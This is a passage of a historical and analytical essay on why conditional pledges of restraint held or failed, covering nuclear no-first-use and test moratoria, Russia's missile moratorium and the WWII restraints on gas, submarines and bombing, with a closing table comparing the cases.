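Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, replied in 2009 that there can be no trap if the government has not guaranteed a nuclear response, and that ambiguity is meant to leave this open. He also could not believe that a president would make such a grave decision for the sake of reputation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009) answers that Tertrais himself appealed to reputation when he warned that allies such as Japan might lose faith in American protection and build their own nuclear weapons.

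Other defenders of ambiguity object to what the United States would give up by making a clearer promise. As a candidate in 2020, Joe Biden favoured a "sole purpose" policy, under which nuclear weapons would serve only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) points out that this would rule out using nuclear weapons, or threatening to use them, against strategic non-nuclear threats. Defense One's *The Dangers of Nuclear Virtue Signaling* (2021) argues that a no-first-use pledge would also divide NATO, since neither Britain nor France has made one, and that words alone would not change an adversary's behaviour. The East German files give this last point some support, because they show that planners ignored even secret evidence that NATO's intentions were defensive.

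Leaders can get out of the trap, though not without some harm. Kennedy felt bound to act over Cuba but chose a blockade rather than an air strike. Roosevelt did not carry out his threat over gas in China, and Obama did not carry out his over Syria. The pressure to carry out a threat would be much greater after an attack on Americans, which neither of those two threats concerned. Sagan proposed plainly promising overwhelming conventional retaliation instead. He conceded that this would deter slightly less, but a president could willingly carry out the threat, and an enemy would still have to worry about the nuclear arsenal.

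### Eight decades without nuclear use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and pledges can explain only a small part of this. There was no lasting no-first-use pledge until 1964, after the Berlin and Cuban crises. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, although it had made no promise covering either country and neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union or China may have contributed, along with doubts about the weapons' military usefulness and a growing belief that using them was morally wrong.

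Wars between nuclear powers also do not show whether pledges or fear of retaliation prevented nuclear use. In 1969 China, which had made a pledge, fought the Soviet Union, which had not yet made one. In 1999 and again in May 2025 India fought Pakistan, which has always refused to make one. None of these countries used nuclear weapons, whether or not they had made a pledge, and all had reason to fear retaliation. The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* cites Indian and Pakistani analysts who found that neither side made or perceived a nuclear threat in the 2025 conflict, although President Donald Trump said he had stopped a nuclear conflict.

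Better evidence that these pledges restrain states would come from a war in which a state with a pledge was losing to an enemy that could not retaliate and had no nuclear ally. If private records showed that leaders refused to use the bomb because they had promised not to, as Admiral Leahy objected to using gas in 1945 because of such a promise, the pledge would deserve credit. China's 1979 war with Vietnam is the closest case. China suffered heavy losses and Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but Vietnam was allied with the Soviet Union, and China could withdraw without facing disaster at home.

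A pledge might also make a rival slower to believe a false alarm. To show this, historians would need records of a government that received a doubtful warning and waited partly because it trusted the enemy's promise. Comparing Russia's nuclear planning before and after it dropped its pledge in 1993 would not isolate the pledge's effect, because Russia's army was collapsing and its relations with the West were improving in the same years.

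## Conditional halts to nuclear tests and missile deployments

In peacetime, rivals can watch for breaches of a promise not to test nuclear weapons or not to station missiles in some region, whereas only a war would show whether a government means its no-first-use pledge. The nuclear powers have several times declared such a halt without a treaty, called a moratorium, and usually made it conditional on what the other side did.

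### The test halt of 1958

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of tests up to then, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing but would be free to resume if the other nuclear powers continued. The United States had announced long before that it would hold tests that spring. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Dwight D. Eisenhower found it peculiar that Moscow would renounce tests "in bold headlines" and take the promise back "in small type" if those American tests went ahead. Jagow's submarine note of 1916 had the same weakness, since Britain was already doing what would release Germany from its pledge.

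Western governments set conditions too. The Australian prime minister, Menzies, later recounted in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that in August 1957 they had proposed a two-year halt to tests, during which governments would work out how to inspect the production of material for bombs. On 22 August 1958, after Western and Soviet scientists had agreed in Geneva that governments could detect tests, Eisenhower made a simpler offer in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). The United States would not test for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". It would then renew the halt each year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress. Britain made a similar offer that day, and also began a new series of tests.

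The Soviet diplomat Arkadev sent Nikita Khrushchev's response to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958). Khrushchev called a one-year halt meaningless because a government needed a year to prepare its next series of tests anyway. He counted more than thirty American explosions since April and declared that Western testing had released the Soviet Union from its March promise. Soviet scientists then tested intensively in the Arctic until the talks opened on 31 October.

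The Soviet Union also tested at another site after the talks had begun, which Eisenhower had named in August as grounds for ending the American halt. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), he announced on 7 November that the Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation". But he kept the halt going "for the time being", although American scientists had stopped their own test series before finishing it. He warned that he would reconsider if Moscow did not soon stop testing, which it did. If Eisenhower had resumed testing, as his condition allowed, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

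### The promises of 1959

The following August the United States extended its halt to the end of 1959. Britain did the same, and the Soviet Union followed a day later, as Time reported. The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) quotes the new Soviet pledge, under which Moscow would be free to resume testing "only in the case of resumption" by the Western powers. This promise was much tighter than the 1958 one, which had also mentioned Soviet security.

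Eisenhower made no pledge of his own in return. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, he complained that Soviet experts would not seriously discuss how well seismic instruments could detect underground explosions. He said that from 1 January the United States would consider itself "free to resume" testing, but would announce any tests in advance. A draft by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1959) shows that on 30 December officials were preparing an answer to questions about how ready the country was to test again.

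Eisenhower added that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. Between January 1960 and August 1961, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran about three dozen experiments in which small amounts of nuclear material reacted, each releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. The government did not regard these as weapons tests, though at least some of them probably were by the standard that the main nuclear powers say they accept today.

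### France and the Soviet decision of 1961

France, which had joined neither the talks nor the halt, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. It tested twice more that year and again in April 1961. The Soviet Union protested and warned that it might have to resume testing, but did not.

On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it did so on 1 September. Its ambassador, Zorin (1961), circulated the government's explanation at the United Nations in *Письмо постоянного представителя Союза Советских Социалистических Республик от 14 сентября 1961 г*. The government argued that France's tests helped all of NATO because France was a member. It asked the Americans and British to imagine Czechoslovakia testing bombs while everybody else held back. It also claimed that the United States was about to test underground and was only looking for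 an excuse.

Although France was a Western power, it had never tested before 1960, so it had nothing to "resume", and the Soviet government waited more than eighteen months after the first French explosion before resuming its own tests. The evidence about the decision suggests other reasons. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume in the autumn because the international situation had worsened and the Soviet Union had tested less than the United States. Sakharov passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests.

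American intelligence reached much the same view without knowing about that meeting. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) guessed that Moscow had decided in late July to resume testing, after many months of preparing the test sites in case it wanted them. Soviet military leaders were pressing for tests, most urgently for work on defence against missiles. Khrushchev also wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) described him as extremely concerned that his prospects there had shrunk since the border through the city closed.

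The first of these documents also contains the best evidence that the condition had some effect. The analysts thought that in early 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume testing soon, which would have let them test too and put the blame on the United States. By July or August they could see that President John F. Kennedy had not decided to resume, and they had to choose whether to test first. If that is right, the 1959 promise gave them a reason to wait, perhaps for some months. It did not outweigh the Berlin crisis and the military's wish to test. The French tests look like a pretext, and so does the talk of imminent American tests, if the CIA was right about what Soviet leaders believed by then.

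The United States learned of the Soviet announcement through intelligence before the broadcast, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Kennedy met his advisers the next morning, then had the White House issue a statement denouncing the announcement as "atomic blackmail" and expressing confidence in the size of the American stockpile (White House, 1961). On 3 September he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that all three countries stop testing in the atmosphere. But the Soviet Union kept testing, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests, which would cause no fallout. The first took place in Nevada ten days later. By early November the Soviet Union had exploded more than fifty devices, including the largest bomb ever tested.

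The condition worked as intended for the Americans in one sense, because they did not resume testing until the other side had plainly broken the halt, but they disliked the result. When Kennedy announced in March 1962 that he would resume atmospheric tests, he vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The treaty the three powers signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground. It had no inspectors either, but it covered only explosions that each government could detect from outside the others' territory.

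### The halt since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, and the United States in September 1992. That year Congress barred American tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton warned that he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested. China did so that October. Clinton ordered the preparations, but in March 1994 he extended the American halt.

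The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. 188 countries have signed it, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country recently ratified it. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

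India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which lifted the ban on testing in American law. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, yet the United States still did not test. In Schelling's terms, the restraint survived proven breaches by others because the advantage of breaking it was small. The United States had already conducted more than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions in history, and Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found specialists agreed that a new round of testing would help other countries catch up.

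President Vladimir Putin made Russia's current promise in February 2023. He told parliament that some people in Washington were thinking about testing, and ordered his officials to make sure that Russia was ready. He said Russia would not test first, but would test if the United States did. In November 2023 he signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the test-ban treaty to match the United States, which had signed but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and repeated that it would not test first.

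At the end of October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Days earlier Putin had announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. It was unclear whether Trump meant missile tests or nuclear explosions. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing the weapons themselves, and that the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clear up the confusion. The energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Trump told an interviewer that Russia and China were testing secretly underground.

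On 5 November Putin asked his ministries and intelligence services for agreed proposals on whether to begin preparing for nuclear tests. His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, recommended starting preparations immediately on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Although neither man could point to an American nuclear explosion, an ambiguous announcement was enough to prompt preparations for a response. Putin had, however, already told his officials in 2023 to be ready to test.

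American officials had suspected Russia and China of very small tests for years. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping strictly to a standard of no nuclear yield. The following year, officials in Trump's first administration discussed an American test but did not carry one out. Early in 2026 his second administration accused China of a very small explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. China denies this. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the monitoring data from that day are inconclusive and that nobody has independently confirmed the American charges.

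As of early December 2026, no government is known to have resumed nuclear explosions. Kimball said in October that no state was openly violating the ban. In September the Russian official Grigory Berdennikov repeated that Russia would not be the first to break the moratorium (Sputnik Serbia, *Јасна порука Москве*, 2026). The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, confirmed that Russia was still observing the moratorium (RT, *МИД*, 2026), but she called Trump's instruction to prepare for tests a direct threat to it (RT, *Захарова*, 2026). On 15 November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov still said that tests might resume, and that Russia would respond if they did (Moscow 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026).

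In 1961 the United States tested within ten days of an order, but it can no longer do so. American officials have estimated that a simple underground explosion would need six to ten months of preparation and that a fully instrumented one would need two to three years. This delay helps because it gives other governments time to see the work and object, and gives presidents time to change their minds. But it also gives a country afraid of being left behind a reason to start preparing early, and its rival may then take the preparations for a decision to test.

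### Russia's promise not to station missiles

In February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving the 1987 treaty under which it and the Soviet Union had given up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It accused Russia of deploying one, the 9M729 cruise missile. Putin replied that Russia would leave the treaty too, but would not station such missiles in Europe or anywhere else until American ones appeared in the same region.

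If the accusation was true, Russia was already breaking this promise when Putin made it. American intelligence believed that Russia had first tested the 9M729 to well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile ground launcher, so that neither set of tests looked like a violation. Russia put the range at 480 kilometres and showed the missile's launch tube to foreign officers. The Americans stayed away because the tube would not show how far the missile could fly. NATO governments backed the American charge and rejected Putin's moratorium as not credible.

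In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the missile at his country 23 times since August. Ukrainian officials reported that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they identified the missile correctly, Russia misstated its range in 2019.

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended. In April 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a launcher for missiles of this kind, to the Philippines for an exercise and then left it there. That July the American and German governments announced that the United States would begin temporary deployments of similar missiles in Germany in 2026. The United States built these missiles because of China as well as Russia. China had never joined the treaty and had built up a large force of such missiles, which is why the army sent Typhon to the Philippines.

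On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry declared that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it. The ministry cited Typhon in the Philippines, a launcher taken to Denmark for exercises, missiles brought to Australia that summer and the plans for Germany. The Philippine deployment was a fair example of what Putin had warned about in 2019. The Danish and Australian cases fit that warning only if a visit for an exercise counts as a deployment, and nothing had arrived in Germany.

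Putin's promise had also applied region by region. If the United States stationed missiles in Asia, Russia would be free to do the same there, but Russia next put missiles in Belarus, which borders NATO. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The following month Putin agreed to station it in Belarus in the second half of 2025. On 1 August 2025, three days before the foreign ministry's announcement, he said that Russian troops had received their first serially produced Oreshnik and that specialists had chosen the sites in Belarus. The missiles went on duty there in December.

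So Russia had arranged the deployment before it gave up the promise, and the renunciation looks like a justification for a decision it had already made. The American missiles may still have influenced that decision. In June 2024 Putin cited the exercises in Denmark and the Philippines when he called for Russia to start producing such weapons. But the Pentagon believes the Oreshnik is based on a missile Russia was testing more than ten years earlier, and the war in Ukraine had given Russia a use for it. Without private records from Moscow, nobody can say how much the American deployments influenced the decision.

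### Proof, suspicion and the size of the stakes

Monitoring stations easily detected the Chinese test of 1993 and the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, but the United States did not resume testing. It had resumed quickly in September 1961, when the Soviet Union, its main rival, broke the moratorium with tests that could improve Soviet weapons. Similarly, the Soviet Union stopped testing under Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1985 and held back through more than twenty American tests. Gorbachev then announced that Soviet testing would resume after the first American test of 1987, and it resumed within a month of that test. A state's decision to resume testing seems to depend less on certainty that another state has tested than on whether it thinks it is losing something by holding back.

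Very small tests leave much more room for argument. The treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT. The Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961 were more than a million times smaller. A government can also hide a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which muffles the shock passing into the rock. The American physicist Albert Latter worked out this method, known as decoupling, in 1959, and it was one reason the early talks stalled.

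On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the accusations against China.

As long as small secret tests are hard to rule out, Russia and the United States could each break the halt believing that the other had done so first. If the United States answered the alleged secret tests with an equally small one, it would regard this as testing "on an equal basis". Russia, which denies having tested, could call it the first breach and respond with a full-sized explosion. SIPRI warned of the same kind of escalation with tear gas and nerve gas. So far, suspicion has led to accusations and preparations, but no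 known test.

Satellites and news photographers can find missile launchers, so the dispute was over what the weapons could do, and inspections could have settled part of it. In October 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 missile out of European Russia if NATO took reciprocal steps. He suggested that Russia and NATO inspect each other's sites, including American missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland, where Russia suspected that the launchers could also fire cruise missiles. The United States and its allies did not take up the offer, which would have let Russia keep a missile they considered illegal.

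The nuclear test ban treaty allows short-notice inspections, but only once it is in force. Until then, Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites. His association and others first proposed this in 2005, and some governments then dismissed it as premature. The United States and China have begun to discuss access. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. A visit now might not establish what happened at Lop Nur in 2020, but regular visits with instruments would make future accusations easier to check.

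## Why some pledges held and others failed

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War with promises of restraint on submarines, bombing and gas. By the spring of 1942 they were keeping only the promise on gas. The war and the two governments were the same in all three cases, so the general stakes cannot explain the difference. Legro, a political scientist, compared the three cases to study why some accidents end a restraint while governments let others pass. He concluded that the outcome depended mainly on a military service's beliefs about the right way to fight, which he called organisational culture.

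### Four theories of accidental escalation

Legro tested his theory against three older ones. Carl von Clausewitz wrote that "friction", the chance mishaps of war, upsets every plan. If friction causes escalation, restraint should fail wherever fighting is intense, operations are complicated and information is poor. In the "security dilemma", one state's precautions frighten another. If this causes escalation, restraint should fail where striking first gives an advantage or where a side must use a weapon or lose it. Traditional organisation theory holds that all armed forces prefer to attack and want freedom from civilian control, so they should press to use any weapon they have practised with.

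In Legro's theory, how an armed service treats a forbidden method depends on whether the method suits its preferred way of fighting. If it does, crews will train for the method and have accidents with it, and commanders will treat an enemy's accident as deliberate. Otherwise, the service will handle the method cautiously, excuse the enemy's accidents and keep quiet about them.

In 1939, the German and British navies each accidentally hit the kind of vessel their submarine crews had trained to sink. The German submarine force had trained to attack merchant shipping, and its first serious accident was the sinking of the liner *Athenia*. The Royal Navy considered the submarine a weapon for weaker powers and trained its crews to attack warships. On 10 September, one British submarine, the *Triton*, torpedoed another, the *Oxley*, by mistake.

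Legro argues that Britain's dependence on sea trade does not fully explain why it disliked submarine attacks on trade. He says that until the late 1930s the Royal Navy's main expected opponent was Japan, which also depended on shipping. Britain could not afford the battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific, but its navy never seriously considered a cheaper submarine blockade.

The two air forces also had different doctrines. Since the First World War the RAF had taught its officers that bombing could win a war by breaking morale, whereas the Luftwaffe had mostly prepared to support the army. On the night of 11 May 1940 British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, in western Germany, possibly without permission. Germany had made its restraint depend on Britain's, yet it did not retaliate then or after the British War Cabinet approved wider attacks on 15 May. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody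 had panicked under the pressure of the battle in France. But when German crews hit London by mistake that August, Britain bombed Berlin the next night.

Legro scored the theories on seven comparisons. His own theory matched the outcome in all seven, and traditional organisation theory in three. Friction and the security dilemma each matched two of the six comparisons for which he gave them a prediction.

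This score somewhat overstates the support for Legro's theory. The *Oxley* was a warship, so sinking it broke no rule about merchant ships. The bombing result holds only for the summer of 1940, because the Luftwaffe had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam and was about to begin the Blitz. Hitler also wanted peace with Britain in June and July 1940, which is a simpler reason for ignoring a few raids. Legro acknowledges that the historian Williamson Murray thinks the Luftwaffe did consider strategic bombing important.

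### Reports of gas that nobody answered

Legro's evidence on gas is stronger, because he found a series of incidents that could have released one side or the other from its promise. During the invasion of Poland, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and caused several German casualties. Poland was Britain's ally, so the wording of the German note of September 1939 gave Germany full liberty of action. But German commanders correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the use of gas. The Foreign Ministry wanted to publicise the incident, but General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, prevented this, apparently because he feared starting a gas war.

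In the summer of 1941, German headquarters received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. The staff conceded that the enemy had perhaps dropped one gas bomb, but decided there was too little objective evidence and did nothing more. At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that the release was an accident, and the German accepted this. This story comes from a British propaganda official, not from either commander's papers.

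The British behaved in much the same way. Late in 1940 their commander in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and proposed threatening retaliation. The War Office refused and ordered that even if Italy did use gas, it should not be publicized. When Churchill promised to protect the Soviet Union in 1942, his chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because Britain could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas. They also ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China, at first because India was vulnerable to a gas attack. In 1944 India was no longer at risk, but they still would not accept the evidence.

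Legro attributes the restraint on gas to the armed forces' dislike of it. German officers favoured fast encirclements, and gas slowed these down. In Britain, the army's artillery branch was responsible for gas, but its officers seemed more interested in their horses than in technical equipment. The RAF did not want to give up space in its bombers for gas.

These incidents count against any simple version of the self-fulfilling clause. German officers were free to retaliate but excused a real breach and several suspected ones. But they were winning at the time and had little need of gas.

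### Cases outside Legro's comparison

Legro's theory fits other cases less well. Before 1941 the United States Navy was as devoted to the battleship as the Royal Navy, and Legro himself says that it neglected the submarine. His theory should therefore predict American restraint, but the navy planned an unrestricted submarine campaign before Japan attacked. Japanese commanders in China likewise came to use gas despite their early dislike of it.

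Even in Britain, the head of the army proposed using gas on the invasion beaches in 1940. His colleagues' objections fit the theory better than his proposal does. Legro's 1994 study concerns accidents, and he might answer that a service's habits still shaped its government's options in these deliberate decisions. But officers could quickly change their beliefs about a weapon once it seemed likely to save a country or win a war.

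Legro's 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?* also compared culture with the strength of the rules themselves. The submarine rule was the most exact of the three restraints of 1939, and it collapsed first.

### Reciprocity across a century of wars

James Morrow, another political scientist, tested the effect of treaties on a much larger set of wars. According to Chilton's review of his book, Morrow took all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991 and divided each into pairs of opposing countries, such as the United States and Japan. He then coded how well each country in a pair complied with the laws of war on nine subjects, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

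In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), Morrow argues that a treaty works only if its members enforce it themselves. He writes that political institutions "must be self-enforcing", so states follow a rule when they believe doing so is in their interest. A treaty helps by making clear what each side should expect and what would justify a response.

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) found that reciprocity was stronger when both opponents had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) quotes Morrow's conclusion that "Unilateral restraint is rare" and summarises his study of 48 wars as showing that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

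Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* found that compliance also differed by subject, depending on how much scope individuals had to break the rule, and that violations tended to come early in a war. A soldier can shoot a prisoner on his own initiative, but gas warfare requires depots, special shells and orders. A government is therefore more likely to keep a promise not to use gas than a promise to treat every prisoner well.

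Joint ratification did not prevent poison gas attacks in the Ethiopian and Iran–Iraq wars, where both sides had joined the Geneva Protocol. Neither attacker was a democracy, so these cases are consistent with Morrow's results. The American submarine campaign is harder to reconcile with those results, because the United States was a democracy that had ratified the rule and planned to break it before Japan did.

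Statistics of this kind cannot easily establish cause. If both sides in a war mistreat prisoners, one may be retaliating against the other, or mutual hatred may be driving both. Governments that mean to obey a treaty are also more likely to ratify it, so some of the compliance might have happened without ratification. The pairs are not independent either. A war with five countries on each side yields 25 pairs and, with both members of each pair coded on nine subjects, 450 entries, many of which would reflect the same few orders from a few governments. A treaty that both sides ratified is also not quite a conditional pledge, since many treaties have no clause releasing the victim of a breach from its own obligations.

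### Military value and fear of reprisal

Scharre and Lamberth argue that governments first weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, meaning the suffering it causes, its danger to civilians or its threat to political order. If governments want a limit, whether it lasts depends on how clear it is, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether each side can see that the other is complying, and how many states must take part. In this account, the limit's legal status makes little or no difference.

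They give most weight to a weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them consider them uniquely effective and have not given them up.

Clear lines and the practical ability to comply help explain what happened to the three restraints of 1939. The rule on gas was simply not to use it. The rules on submarines and bombers allowed the weapon but limited its targets, and crews could not reliably keep to those limits at night or under attack. The submarine rule was clear, but a captain still took a serious risk by following it, so the two factors need to be considered separately.

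In their later article, Lamberth and Scharre add that states find it harder to keep a rule they can break by accident. Their main example is the stray raid on London, but the generally poor navigation of bomber crews is better evidence for the point.

Much of the record on gas supports Scharre and Lamberth's view that fear of reprisal restrains armies in war, since those who used gas after 1918 mostly attacked people who could not retaliate in kind. But this fear cannot explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in the summer of 1945, or why Germany did not use it against the Poles in 1939, unless German commanders feared retaliation from Britain and France.

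### A moral taboo

The political scientist Richard Price gives a different account in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He asks why governments treated gas as a separate category, since fear of retaliation applies to high explosive too, and most new weapons shocked people at first and then became ordinary. Price traces the exception to politics and history, starting with the Hague ban of 1899, which singled out gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. The ban failed in 1915, but people still argued afterwards that using gas needed a special justification, and governments came to treat abstaining from it as a mark of civilised conduct.

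Legro notes that American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people thought it illegitimate to use gas for the same task. This comparison supports Price, because neither military value nor the amount of suffering explains the distinction. Italy, Iraq and Syria all denied using gas, but they would have had little reason to deny using artillery.

Leaders easily set the taboo against gas aside in private, as Mussolini did in 1935 and Churchill in 1944, which is a problem for Price's argument. Price can reply that Europeans did not extend their idea of civilised war to Africans, so the attacks on Ethiopia left the taboo intact among Europeans. That may be true, but a taboo that protects only certain victims closely resembles restraint based on fear of retaliation, because in the 1930s the people it didn't protect also had no gas to retaliate with.

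Price's argument and the argument from fear are partly compatible. The stigma made "no gas" an obvious limit, and fear gave each side a reason to keep to it. Scharre and Lamberth come close to saying this when they observe that far more armies would use gas if military value were all that mattered, since it at least forces an enemy to fight in masks. They also describe how people come to see a weapon as inhumane as "path-dependent and not always logical". In their later article, Lamberth and Scharre accept that a taboo has helped protect countries without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack, though they treat this as a rare exception and think the taboo may be weakening.

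### The cases compared

The table below covers the main pledges and rules from 1899 to 2026. "Military value" means what the decision-makers expected to gain at the time.

| Case | What would release the state | Could the other side answer in kind? | Military value | Who broke it | Role of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899–1915 | An outside state joins the war | Yes, within months | Unproven, but hopes were high | Germany, then Britain | Irrelevant |
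| German submarine pledge to the US, 1916–17 | American efforts fail to make all belligerents follow "the laws of humanity" | No, the US was neutral | Very high | Germany | Pretext |
| Submarine rules, Germany and Britain, 1939–40 | No release; exceptions for a ship that refuses to stop or resists | Hardly, few German merchant ships were at sea | High for Germany, low for Britain | Germany | Partial cause for British ships, pretext for neutral ones |
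| Submarine rules, US and Japan, 1941 | The same | Yes | Very high for the US | Japan by a few hours, but the US had already planned to | Irrelevant |
| City bombing, 1939–42 | An opponent fails to keep the same rules | Yes, except Poland | High for Britain, lower for Germany | Germany in Poland; disputed in the west | Mainly pretext |
| Gas, Germany and the Western Allies, 1939–45 | The enemy infringes the ban | Yes | Moderate | Nobody | Probably helped restraint |
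| Gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No release | No | High | Italy | Pretext (a claimed reprisal) |
| Gas in China, 1937–45 | Japan persists (Roosevelt's warning of 1942) | China no, the US yes | Moderate | Japan, which had not ratified the ban | Irrelevant |
| Gas in the Iran–Iraq war, 1983–88 | The enemy does not respect the ban | Not for most of the war | High | Iraq | Pretext |
| Nuclear no-first-use pledges, since 1964 | An enemy uses nuclear weapons first | Usually | Very high | Nobody; Russia withdrew its pledge in 1993 | Unknown |
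| Nuclear test halt, 1958–61 | Western powers resume testing | Yes | High for the Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Pretext, after perhaps causing some delay |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | The first American test of 1987 | Yes | Moderate | Nobody; the US had promised nothing | Worked as announced |
| Nuclear test halt, since the 1990s | Another state tests | Yes | Low for the US | None of the main powers, as far as is known | Unknown |
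| Russian missile moratorium, 2019–25 | American missiles appear in the same region | Yes | High | Russia, perhaps from the start | Probably pretext |

The clause does not look like the main cause of the breach in any of the fourteen cases. It comes closest in the autumn of 1939, when the German navy used British precautions to argue for attacking British ships. In the ten cases where a state broke or abandoned its restraint, it expected a large gain, faced a victim that could not retaliate in kind, or both. The other side's ability to retaliate was not enough by itself to preserve restraint, since Britain and Germany both bombed cities even though each could retaliate.

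### Doubtful entries and missing cases

Several of these entries are debatable. The 1936 submarine rules had no reciprocity clause, so "partial cause" refers to two exceptions that Germany stretched. The entry on bombing depends on whether the promise covered Poland. The entry "nobody" for the gas promises is right only if one disregards the mustard gas at Jasło. The first entry may also understate the role of fear. Scharre and Lamberth mention American newspaper reports of a French shell that released poison gas. The reports were wrong, but they may have spurred Germany to develop its own gas. If so, the false reports contributed to the 1915 breach, although no clause was involved.

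The column on military value is open to a more serious objection. People usually judge how much leaders expected to gain by breaking a restraint from what the leaders then did, so the expected gain looks high whenever they broke it. Holtzendorff's tonnage forecast and the American planning papers of 1940 avoid this problem because officers wrote them before the decision, but the judgement on the Russian missiles does not.

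The evidence for the label "pretext" is also uneven. For Germany in 1917 and Italy in 1935, historians have the private orders and can compare their dates with the public timetable. German papers became public after the country's defeats in the two world wars, through a parliamentary inquiry, the Nuremberg trials and captured archives. For Iraq and present-day Russia, historians have mostly the public timetable. A government that invokes a clause late looks cynical, but the timetable doesn't show what its leaders feared.

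Fourteen cases are too few to tell the explanations apart. Even if retaliation, military value, service culture, clear lines and moral stigma were each simply present or absent, they would form 32 combinations, more than twice the number of cases. The cases are also not independent, since five date from the Second World War and often involve the same leaders. The restraint on gas in Europe is the best-known success, but it is one of the least useful tests because nearly every explanation predicts it. Both sides could retaliate, the weapon was of doubtful value, the armies disliked it, the line was clear and people thought it shameful.

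Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more informative. The American submarine order is better explained by military value than by culture. The Ethiopian case is better explained by fear than by treaties or taboo. American restraint towards Japan in 1945 is better explained by stigma, or by the promise itself, than by fear, but this evidence covers only the three months before the war ended.

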